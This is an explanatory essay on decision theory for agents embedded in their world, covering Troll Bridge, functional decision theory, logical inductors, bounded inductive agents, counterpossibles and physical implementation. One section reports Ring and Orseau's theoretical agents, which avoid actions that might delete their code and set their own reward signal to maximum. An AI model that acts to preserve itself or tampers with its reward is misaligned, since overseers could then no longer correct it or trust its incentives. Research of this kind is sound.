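PA is consistent as far as anyone knows, so crossing is safe, and a one-line program that returns "cross" gets 10. Suppose the agent follows modal updateless decision theory with PA as its proof system, and checks crossing before staying. It crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. A proof that crossing yields 0 would make no difference. Since crossing never yields 0, PA would then prove that the agent doesn't cross, and therefore also that crossing yields 10. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

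1. Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only because PA proves that crossing pays 10. Together with B, this gives a proof that the agent doesn't cross.
3. But PA can also check that it proves that crossing pays 10, and that this makes the agent cross. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA has now proved a contradiction. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
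5. So if PA proves B, then B is true. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.

PA also proves that staying yields 0. It doesn't prove that crossing yields 10. If it did, that result and B would together imply that the agent doesn't cross, but the proof would make the agent cross, so PA would be unsound. The agent therefore stays and gets 0.

An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 crosses this bridge. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that the troll will do nothing and that crossing yields 10. The optimality result predicts this, since the payoff depends only on the action and the first agent lacks only a true axiom. But if the troll tests the consistency of PA+1 instead, the PA+1 agent doesn't cross, for the same reason the first agent didn't.

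### Is the refusal a mistake?

A commenter on the post defends the agent by restating its reasoning in ordinary words. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so the bridge would blow up and it had better not cross. On this reading, the agent is right to be careful, because its safety depends on the consistency of its logic and it acts only on what it can prove.

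According to *Troll Bridge*, the refusal is understandable on these grounds, but the agent's belief about crossing is at fault. The agent is certain that the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. The post compares this to a chess player who rejects a move because only a madman would play it, and who assumes he would keep playing badly afterwards. He should first work out where the move leads. Otherwise he may avoid a good move only because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because he always avoids it. The commenter replied that an agent can seldom prove an action insane before looking at its consequences, and asked for an example in chess. The response in the thread was that such cases may be rare but still test whether a theory of counterfactuals is right.

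Troll Bridge resembles the smoking lesion problem, an old objection to evidential decision theory. In that problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential decision theorist may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. The proof-based agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of inconsistency. Both add "I take this action" to what they know and look at what follows, as if they had observed the action.

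A version with probabilities makes the refusal harder to defend. The agent is certain of everything it can prove. Its chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and it stays if it assigns probability zero to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and it stays in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing has utility −10. It would then never cross to maximize expected utility, so if it crossed, the chicken rule would be the cause and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing has utility −10, and it stays.

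Even an agent that deals in probabilities is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion, whatever probability it gives to its logic being sound. It therefore does not weigh a small risk against the gain of 10, and it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only 0.000001. Experience may not help either. *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the proof, that a learning agent that sometimes acts at random can cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then stop for good when it discovers the argument.

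But in this version the troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing. That makes the problem unfair by the usual standard, so someone who judges theories only on fair problems can set it aside. The version with PA is fair, since the troll checks only whether the agent crosses and whether PA is consistent, but not crossing is easier to excuse there. A defender of proof-based agents can therefore answer each version separately, but she can't easily explain the agent's certainty about the explosion, which is the same in both.

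Another objection is that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when its searches fail or two actions tie. *Troll Bridge* answers that one can change the troll to suit the agent, and that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action. But fitting the troll to one agent's code makes the problem even less fair.

Giving up the chicken rule would be drastic, since it would allow ordinary spurious proofs again, and these are much more common than trolls. Keeping it means accepting that some agents will refuse to cross safe bridges. The other option is to find an account of logical counterfactuals that doesn't depend on what an agent can prove about itself.

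## Can counterfactual choices be defined in another way?

A proof-based agent judges an action by what it can prove would follow from it, and it goes wrong when the proof relies on facts about the agent's own behaviour. Functional decision theory keeps those facts out of the calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who set out the theory in *Functional Decision Theory*, adapt the causal graphs of causal decision theory, in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave them. Pearl writes do(act = a) for the operation that cuts an act's links to its causes, sets it to a, and recalculates what lies downstream. If V is utility and E means expected value, the two theories choose the a that maximises:

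- Causal decision theory: E(V | do(act = a))
- Functional decision theory: E(V | do(output of the agent's function = a))

In the functional version, the output of the agent's decision function has its own node in the graph. Arrows run from that node to everything that computes the function or accurately predicts its output, including the agent's own act, the acts of its copies and the forecast of a good predictor.

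In the five-and-ten problem, the arrows run from the function's output to the note the agent takes, and from the note to the agent's money. Setting the output to "ten" gives $10, and setting it to "five" gives $5. What the agent already knows about its output doesn't matter, because setting the output overwrites that value. In Troll Bridge, nobody would draw an arrow from the agent's output to the consistency of arithmetic, so the agent expects 10 from crossing and crosses.

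### The arrows decide the answer

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. An arrow runs from the function's output to the prediction, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the smoking lesion problem similar numbers. Smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1 million. The lesion gives 99% of its carriers cancer, and 1% of other people get it. They draw no arrow from the function's output to the lesion, so the risk of cancer is the same whatever the output is, and the agent smokes. If there were such an arrow, and an output of "smoke" meant having the lesion, smoking would be worth $11,000 and refraining $990,000. The formula and these figures are the same as for two-boxing and one-boxing, so the two problems differ only in whether the modeller draws that arrow.

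They leave it out because a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion doesn't. That separates these two cases well enough, but a human predictor might rely partly on imagining the agent's thoughts and partly on a statistic about people of the agent's age, and it isn't clear what the arrow should look like then. Relations between mathematical facts are harder still. If 6288 + 1048 came to 7337 instead of 7336, would 6289 + 1048 come to 7338 or stay at 7337?

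Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general answer. They would need an operation that takes any logical statement and works out what would be the case if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so their theory takes the graph as an input. They call the lack of a satisfactory account the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory, and describe learning the graph from observation and experiment as "perhaps the largest open problem" in studying it.

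They also consider an apparent solution, which is to ask what would happen if the agent used a different decision function. There is nothing impossible about that, but the predictor has made a forecast about the function the agent really uses. The agent would therefore have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved like the other one, which raises the original question again.

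They still regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because the conjecture is unsettled and a mathematician who supposes it false may be right, whereas an agent that has worked out its own output has to suppose something it knows to be false. They also argue, more modestly and more convincingly, that the agent only needs to know how predictions of its action would change, and that people handle that question fairly well without a theory.

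### Betting on mathematical facts

An agent that was uncertain about its own output could evaluate its choices without a graph, using ordinary conditional probabilities. For example, it could calculate how much money it should expect given that it takes the $10. But its output follows mathematically from its source code, and standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every mathematical consequence. To be uncertain about its output, the agent needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted.

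*Logical Induction* (2016) gives a standard for such probabilities and an algorithm that meets it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The prices change daily as a theorem prover works through proofs. They form a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If a pattern among the true statements is simple enough for such a strategy to exploit, the strategy profits until the prices reflect the pattern, often long before the statements are proved.

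The agent can then choose the action given which the market's expected payoff is highest. This is evidential decision theory applied to the agent's own code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) derives evidential reasoning differently. Its agents learn to predict their own actions together with their observations, so each action is evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents.

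### Why an untaken action keeps its bad reputation

This approach runs into the five-and-ten problem again. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor fails, and they credit Scott Garrabrant with explaining why. It fails because of bets that depend on an action the agent doesn't take.

Let A be "the agent takes the $10" and B be "the agent gets $10". A trader who thinks the probability of B given A is below q can sell one share of "A and B" and buy q shares of A. If A is true, he gains q when B is false and loses 1 − q when B is true. If A is false, all the shares are worthless and, at a fair price, he breaks even.

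Suppose one very rich trader keeps betting that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The market's expected payoff for taking the $10 falls to almost zero, so the agent takes the $5. A is then false, so the trader gets his money back and makes the same bet the next day. Because he never loses, he can keep the agent taking the $5 forever, and the market still meets the standard. Making the prices consistent with the short proof that taking the $10 pays $10 repairs this example, but it doesn't help when the agent has to learn the effects of its actions from experience.

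The usual remedy is forced exploration. If the market price of an action falls below a small number ε, the agent takes that action. With ε at 1%, the agent at first takes the $10 on about one day in a hundred. The trader loses his bets on those days, and the agent soon takes the $10 almost every day. *Embedded Agency* adds that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those days as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

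One drawback is that an agent that tries everything will eventually try something disastrous. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives the example of a button that destroys the world.

### What exploration teaches about predictors

Exploration also shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action as a rule. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her source code. If she steals only on rare, unpredictable occasions, the interviewer may not foresee it and may still hire her, so she learns that stealing benefits her. But if she stole as a policy, the interviewer would see that in her code and turn her down.

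Newcomb's problem shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the predictor has only the information available to the agent's own market, and puts $1 million times the price of "the agent one-boxes" into box B. With ε at 1%, an agent that normally one-boxes gets about $990,000. On the days when it explores, it takes both boxes and gets about $991,000. It learns that two-boxing pays $1,000 more and starts two-boxing by default. The price of one-boxing then falls to about 1%, so box B holds about $10,000 and the agent gets about $11,000 on most days. Exploring doesn't return it to one-boxing, because on the days when it one-boxes it gets only about $10,000.

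A causal decision theorist would say the agent has learned the truth, since the second box did add $1,000 every day. Anyone who thinks one-boxing is rational has to say exploration measured the wrong thing. If the predictor could foresee the exploration, the data would favour one-boxing. What the agent learns therefore depends on whether the predictor can see its random numbers.

### Counterfactuals as the agent's own beliefs

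*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes to stop looking for the correct counterfactuals. Probability theory constrains how beliefs must fit together, for instance by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, but it doesn't determine which beliefs are right in a given situation. A theory of counterfactuals could do the same, letting the agent hold its own views about untaken actions within a few rules. One rule is that if the agent believes B would follow from an action and then takes the action, B must be true. The agent can therefore test its beliefs about any action it is willing to take.

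A second constraint is that an agent's counterfactual expectations must agree with its conditional ones. Otherwise, according to the post, a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from the agent. This constraint seems to lead back to evidential decision theory, under which the agent refuses to cross the bridge in Troll Bridge.

The post's solution is to let the counterfactual and conditional expectations agree in fact without calculating one from the other. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The Troll Bridge argument begins by supposing a proof that crossing yields −10. Under that supposition, the conditional expectation for crossing becomes −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10. The agent would still cross, for a good reason, and the troll would do nothing. The existence of the proof therefore doesn't imply its conclusion, so Löb's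 theorem can't be applied. Since no such proof exists, the conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10, leaving no difference between the two expectations for the bookmaker to exploit.

One objection is that the troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. The post argues that such a troll would punish everyone who doesn't follow evidential decision theory, and evidential decision theorists don't cross anyway. Nobody could cross that bridge safely, so not crossing would no longer be a mistake. A more serious problem is that nothing yet explains why the two expectations would agree. The post says this requires rules that bring them together as the agent learns but let them differ under a supposition, and acknowledges that it hasn't constructed any.

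### Learning only from what happened

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer go further and leave the payoffs of untaken actions undefined. Their agent faces a long sequence of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. The theory concerns only the rewards the agent actually receives.

The test case has two options. The safe option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same decision, and 0 otherwise. An agent with correct beliefs about both payoffs can't choose the better option. If it chooses the safe option, the other would have paid 1, and if it chooses the other, it gets 0 when the safe option would have paid 0.5.

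In each round, the agent makes a choice and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen further and further short of the promises.

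They build such an agent as an auction. In each round the hypotheses bid their promises, and none can bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. A bidder who chooses the risky option always gets 0, since the agent has then not chosen the safe one:

| Advice and promise | Reward when followed | Change in the bidder's wealth |
|---|---|---|
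| Safe option, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Other option, 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Other option, 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

Hypotheses that recommend the other option run out of money, while the first hypothesis can keep bidding. Each hypothesis receives a small allowance so that none disappears for good. For example, hypothesis i might get 1/(n × i²) in round n. Every hypothesis then receives an unlimited amount over time, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero. The agent ends up choosing the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

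The auction makes the five-and-ten problem harmless. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises $10 outbids any hypothesis that accurately promises $5 for taking the $5, and the agent receives the promised $10 when it follows the recommendation. In the stock market, a rich trader could stop the agent from taking the $10 by betting against it, whereas in the auction, a bidder who thinks the $10 is worthless can only bid low for taking it, which doesn't stop others from bidding high. Nesov's chicken rule protected proof-based agents in a similar way, by making them try any action they had ruled out.

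### What the agent gives up

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option gives at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify both the option and that reward, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that high. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, one-boxing is such an option, so the agent learns to one-box. The agent also learns to value bets on distant digits of π as it would value bets on coin tosses, if programs with its computing power can't predict the digits.

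When two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, they can settle on mutual cooperation. The folk theorem for repeated games doesn't explain this, because each agent cares only about its reward in the current round. Mutual cooperation is only one possible outcome, since two such agents can approach any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves with a fixed action.

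The guarantees all concern the long run, so they don't cover a single decision, or even the first million. The agent also ignores how its choice affects later decisions. It needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, so it can't consider every hypothesis that is as complex as itself. As with forced exploration, it has to be able to survive the mistakes it makes while testing. The Newcomb result holds only if one-boxing pays off every time the agent does it, including in tests, so the predictor has to foresee those too.

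The theory offers no way to work out what a fixed program would have got by choosing otherwise. Oesterheld and colleagues would count that as an advantage. Research on repeated choices often measures an agent by its regret, which is the difference between its rewards and what another option would have given. In their test case, a deterministic agent that always takes the safe option gets 0.5 per round and has a regret of 0.5, because the other option would have given 1. Yet the agent can't get more than 0.5. Choosing randomly could reduce the regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality requires this, partly because reducing regret can mean getting less reward.

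### When the "if" part is impossible

Philosophers have studied the same kind of statement without programs. They call a counterfactual whose "if" part is impossible a counterpossible. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, use two standard examples about Thomas Hobbes, who believed he could construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass:

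- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.
- If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised.

The first seems false and the second true. But in the accounts of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the most similar possible worlds where its first part holds. No possible world contains a squared circle, so nothing can make either statement false, and both are trivially true. Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true in this way. Timothy Williamson defends it because it keeps the logic strong.

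Under vacuism, if a program takes the $5, then "if it had taken the $10, it would have got $10" and "if it had taken the $10, it would have got nothing" are both true. A decision-maker therefore can't use such statements to compare its options. Possible worlds improve on the "if" of ordinary logic for ordinary events, but not for the output of a fixed program, because a false statement about that output is false in every possible world.

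A vacuist could reply that an agent should ask about its physical act instead. The machine could have handed over the other note if a cosmic ray had struck it. This makes the "if" part of the counterfactual possible, but it gives causal decision theory's answer in Newcomb's problem, because the ray would not have changed the prediction.

The alternative is to add impossible worlds. Daniel Nolan did so, with the condition that any possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible one. Huang and Wen object to treating all impossible worlds alike. They think someone who supposes that gold has atomic number 50 can still reason logically and conclude that gold would be a metal, but someone who supposes a contradiction may not be able to. Their system therefore has some worlds where laws of metaphysics are false but classical logic holds, and others where logic can fail.

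When a program returns five, it isn't obvious what kind of world should make "this program returns ten" true. If logic can fail in that world, the model may make any statement true there, so the program may get $10, nothing, or both. If the world obeys logic, some law of arithmetic must fail, and someone has to specify which. In both cases a "selection function" picks the worlds that count. The logic doesn't supply this function, which has the same role as the arrows in functional decision theory. Impossible worlds therefore allow an agent to hold that one counterpossible is true and another false, but the agent still needs a selection function to determine which is true.

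### Does the model create the problem?

Determinism alone doesn't cause the difficulty. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Pearl restricts his method to deterministic domains partly because he thinks counterfactuals can't be defined without determinism. If a timer controls a lamp's switch, we can work out what would happen if the switch were on at noon by replacing the rule that connects the switch to the timer. The person who does this stands outside the system and has already decided which part to replace.

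*Embedded Agency* makes the same observation about decision problems. Someone who describes the five-and-ten problem and then tries out different agents in it has already done "most of the work" by dividing the world into an agent and a surrounding world with a hole where the agent goes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* also relies on such a division. It advises agents to maximise their own counterfactual utility, and judges a theory by imagining that education or policy makes a whole population follow that theory. An agent inside the world isn't given this division and has to work it out for itself.

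Certainty about one's own action also causes trouble for agents that aren't modelled as programs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an evidential decision theorist who is certain that she will take both boxes. She can't condition on one-boxing, so she takes both boxes, which confirms her belief. They credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with pointing out in 1977 that extreme beliefs can make such an agent do anything.

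Modelling her as a program exposes a problem that any agent with enough self-knowledge would have, and it also adds two difficulties. A person could have acted differently if her past had been different, but a given program has the same output on a given input whatever the past. And if an agent can prove things about its own code, Löb's theorem can lead it to spurious proofs, even if it starts with no opinion about what it will do. *When to take one box, when to take two* expresses doubt that the correct choice in Newcomb's problem is the same for an AI as for a human.

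People don't seem to have this trouble when choosing between $5 and $10. *Embedded Agency* imagines someone who knows she will take the $10 and asks herself what would happen if she took the $5. She may conclude something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind. This belief is harmless because it concerns the worse option. A formal agent can have an equally absurd belief about the $10 and take the $5 because of it.

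## Is a physical agent a program?

The world programs described so far contain a line that calls the agent. A person or a robot has no such line around it, because it is a region of the world and consists of the same matter as the rest. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can touch his brain. Emmy plays real life, which contains her. An embedded agent like Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways:

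- It has no clear input and output channels.
- It is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of it.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- It consists of ordinary parts, which can change, break or work against each other.

An embedded agent is smaller than its world and has to reason about itself, which limits what it can work out about that world. It also has no clear input and output channels and is made of ordinary physical parts, which raises the more basic question of whether it is a program at all.

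### What the program model gets right

Alexei's mathematical counterpart is AIXI, an idealised learner defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every world that a program could compute, assigns each a probability, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so none of the worlds it considers contains an exact copy of it or a predictor that runs one. AIXI therefore can't represent a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy.

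A program can be part of a world that another program computes, and other agents in that world can copy, read and predict it. The same is true of Emmy, if someone can scan her. Demski and Garrabrant point out that copies are one reason an embedded agent lacks clear input and output channels. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, one robot's decision might count as controlling only its own body or both bodies. A world program makes this ambiguity explicit when it calls `policy` twice.

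### The boundaries that come back

In other respects, a program in a program game is still like Alexei. Opponents can read its code but can't edit it, and the file a predictor reads on Monday is the one that runs on Friday. A physical file sits in memory that heat, a rival, a software update or the agent itself can alter. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, can in principle change its own source code.

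The model also fixes where information enters and leaves. A function receives its arguments and returns one value. A real computer also responds to the temperature of the room and to knocks on its casing. It gives off heat and noise and draws a varying amount of electricity, and an observer may learn something from these about what it is computing. The modeller has to decide which of these effects count as inputs and outputs.

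The hardware in the model never fails, which is one reason an agent can be certain of what its code will do. A commenter on *Embedded Agency* asks how Emmy could know her source code perfectly, or even be certain that she is a computing device. Doubt would give her a reason to keep investigating the $10 note after she finds a proof that it is worth nothing. But doubt doesn't reliably protect her. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still run into the usual trouble within that 95%.

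Finally, the model leaves out the time that computing takes and its physical effects. DupocBot can search every proof up to a billion characters long without anything else in the game changing. In the physical world, someone may take the $10 note before the search ends. The search also uses energy and warms the room. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, observe that an embedded agent can't compute anything without affecting its environment, so an agent that calculates the consequences of its actions has to include itself in the calculation.

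### Letting the world rewrite the agent

Some researchers have removed these boundaries one at a time. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, from 1995, accounts for the time computing takes. The agent's program runs for a fixed period between observations, say a hundredth of a second. If it hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine takes a default action. The best agent is the program that does best on that machine. But the machine is still modelled as outside the world, so nothing in the world can damage it.

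In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, whereas in an earlier paper they had only let it read the code. At each step, the agent outputs an action and a proposal for its own next code. The environment returns an observation and the code the agent will actually have. An imaginary, infinitely fast device outside the world still runs that code.

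An agent can now die, because the environment can replace its code with code that no longer pursues its goal. Ring and Orseau describe a survival agent that scores 1 at every step where its code is the original and 0 otherwise. They place it in an environment where one of the two actions deletes the agent for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks it likely enough that the action has this effect, it never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless.

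Ring and Orseau then consider an agent that seeks reward and has a device for setting its own observations, including the reward signal. The agent sets its reward to the maximum, after which it can lose reward only by losing its code. In a simple case, its code can be replaced only by a "simpleton" program that sets the signal to zero. They argue that the best reward-seeker then behaves exactly like the best survival agent. If its code were protected, the same agent would have nothing to lose by using the device, so assuming that the code is protected changes the agent's predicted behaviour.

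### Letting the world run the agent

In their 2012 paper, Orseau and Ring remove the outside device as well. The environment computes the agent, much as physical processes carry out whatever a brain does. As a program, such a world looks like this:

```
def world(memory):
    while True:
        memory = next_state(memory)
```

Nothing here calls `agent`. The agent is some part of `memory`, and the rule that updates everything else updates it too.

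One of their examples is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which updates each cell based on its neighbours. A designer chooses the starting state of the cells inside a square, but not of those outside it. A small pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and moving patterns called gliders may enter the square and destroy it. If the designer wants the heart to last, the best agent is the starting pattern whose heart is expected to survive longest. In a large enough square, that pattern may have to detect and avoid gliders.

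In general, let π₁ be the starting program, with at most l bits, and let π₂, π₃ and so on be what the agent's part of the world contains at later steps. Orseau and Ring define the value of a history as

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

The sum runs over all possible contents πₜ at the next step. ρ is the probability that the environment produces πₜ, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value.

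No symbol in the formula stands for an action or an observation. Orseau and Ring say that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or vanish once the two interact, and that πₜ is then only a window onto part of the environment. They conclude that only those who write π₁ make genuine choices, and that even these writers are part of the environment. They concede that their framework makes it harder to reason about an agent's actions, which could be a step backward for systems with narrow tasks.

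The table compares these models with the program game.

| Model | Can the world change the agent's code? | What runs the code? | Does computing take time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | An unlimited device outside the world | No |
| Program game | No | A reliable machine outside the game | Only if the rules set a limit |
| Bounded optimality | No | A particular machine outside the world | Yes |
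| Code stored in the world | Yes | An unlimited device outside the world | No |
| Code stored and run by the world | Yes | The world | Yes |

The last row is closest to Emmy's situation, but she can't use it to decide what to do. Like the Env rule, it compares what a designer could install, except that the designer installs starting programs instead of policies. It doesn't define the options for a program that is already running. One boundary also remains at the first step, when the designer needs an empty region of l bits to fill.

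### Does a learner have one program?

Many methods for studying agents assume that the policy stays fixed while the world changes. For example, a researcher who infers a person's goals from a series of actions has to assume that the goals stayed the same. But people learn, form habits and forget. Someone who puts off her tax return may expect to be just as willing to do it next month, although each delay makes her more likely to delay again.

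The natural reply is that a learner's program is the rule by which it learns. A chess program that adjusts a table of numbers after every game changes its data but not its code. Its policy then assigns an action to each complete history of observations, so learning is part of how a fixed policy responds to its input.

This keeps the program fixed but makes knowing it less useful to other agents. Suppose two copies of a learner spend a year apart and then meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they compare their programs together with their data, as CliqueBot would, they will not match and will defect. Even a learner and yesterday's backup of it would defect against each other. If they compare only their learning rules, each will cooperate with a copy that may have learned to exploit it. A predictor that has read the learning rule must still predict everything the agent will observe before choosing.

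The learning rule can change too, through an update, an injury or self-modification. One can look for a deeper rule that governs those changes, but if every part of the agent can change, the only rules that stay fixed are the laws of physics. Those are the same for all agents, so they can't be used to distinguish one agent from another.

### Does a rock run every program?

In a program game, players submit their programs as text, so it is clear which program each player submitted. If someone says that a brain or a predictor's machinery runs a program, we have to ask which program it runs. On a simple account, a physical system runs a program if its physical states can be matched to the program's states so that both go through the same sequence.

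The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that on such an account, every ordinary object runs every program of a certain kind. For example, a program might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock observed at four moments is in four different physical states, s₁ to s₄, because it is always changing slightly. If we match A to "s₁ or s₃" and B to "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does. The same kind of matching works for any finite run of any program that takes no input. John Searle similarly argued in 1990 that, on the standard definition, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If Putnam and Searle are right, it means nothing to say that two agents run the same program.

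David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also determines what would happen in cases that never arise. CliqueBot would defect against an altered text even if nobody ever sent it one. Putnam's matching covers only the states the rock went through, not what it would have done from any other state. Chalmers found that requiring a match in those other cases too isn't strict enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet that requirement for any program without input. He therefore also required each part of the program's state to match a part of the system. If the state consists of a thousand bits, the system needs a thousand separate parts, each depending on the others as the program's rules require, and an ordinary rock isn't organised that way.

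These conditions are a reply to the claim that everything runs every program. They still allow one system to run several programs at once, as a laptop does.

### MacAskill's two calculators

The philosopher William MacAskill bases an objection to functional decision theory on that remaining freedom. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another exposition of the theory, all instances of the agent's decision algorithm change together in the hypothetical cases the agent considers. The theory therefore requires a fact about which parts of the world are instances of that algorithm.

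In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't, so for 2 + 2 it shows −4. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then flips its sign, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If the sign means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, with no further fact about whether they run the same algorithm.

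Chalmers's conditions don't settle this case, because both readings fit the calculator's parts and work for every sum. MacAskill argues that in Newcomb's problem it is equally arbitrary whether a predictor that simulates the agent is running the agent's algorithm. Functional decision theory would recommend one-boxing if it is and two-boxing if it isn't. He adds that if some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice. Chalmers's conditions make such an accidental match very unlikely, so the calculators are a harder case for the theory than the economy.

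One can reply that the agent doesn't need the two algorithms to be the same. Anyone who knows that the ordinary calculator shows 4 can work out that the foreign one shows −4. Similarly, suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma run the same program in two languages that differ only in swapping capital and lowercase letters. Each can prove that translating a program from one language to the other doesn't change what it does, and therefore that if she cooperates, so will the other player. Proof-based agents already work this way, without having to determine whether two things are the same program.

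This answers the calculator example, but it starts with both players already described as programs. An agent facing a physical predictor also needs a description of the predictor, and MacAskill can ask what makes one description correct. Physics may help, since whether box B contains the money doesn't depend on how anyone reads a minus sign. But the agent still has to identify itself in the physical description before it can work out what follows from its output.

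Demski, who had commented on a draft of the essay, gives a different reply in the discussion below it. He thinks other theories have the same difficulty when the agent is a physical computer that can prove things about its own actions, and that functional decision theory at least makes the difficulty explicit. He points to updateless decision theory, which gives definite answers when the problem is given as a single-player game tree, because the tree's author has already marked every point where the agent decides. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) likewise accepts that the original theory may be underdefined and proposes building better-defined variants.

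Defenders also say that we need facts about computation anyway, for example to decide which organisms or machines can suffer. That is a reason to look for an account of when a system runs a program, but it doesn't provide one.

### How alike is alike enough?

Even with agreed descriptions, two agents may be only partly alike. The programs `by_division` and `by_subtraction` have the same policy until one of them runs out of time. CliqueBot treats them as different, while a theory about functions may treat them as the same on short files and different on long ones. Two players can also run identical code on different inputs, for instance if one sits in a red room and the other in a blue one. They will act alike if the colour does not affect the code's output, which someone has to establish.

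What an agent should do can depend on whether a simulation of it received the same input. In another of MacAskill's examples, an agent must take one of two boxes. Left contains a bomb that will kill the agent, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor who almost never errs simulated the agent beforehand and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. MacAskill objects that functional decision theory recommends Left even though the agent can see the bomb. A commenter asks what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, its input differed from the real agent's. A sensible program takes Left when it sees no bomb and Right when it sees one, so a bomb would appear only if the predictor had made a mistake, and even updateless decision theory then recommends Right. MacAskill's objection therefore works only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

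Many predictors don't simulate anyone. MacAskill imagines one that bases its predictions only on the fact that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. It doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so functional decision theory seems to recommend two-boxing. Demski suggests accepting this result. MacAskill answers that the theory then loses much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

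He also imagines a physical process that causes both a tendency to one-box and money in box B. At first the process is only a cause, like the lesion in the smoking problem. He then makes it more complicated step by step until it is a full predictor. The theory recommends two-boxing at the start and one-boxing at the end, so at some step a tiny physical change must reverse the theory's advice.

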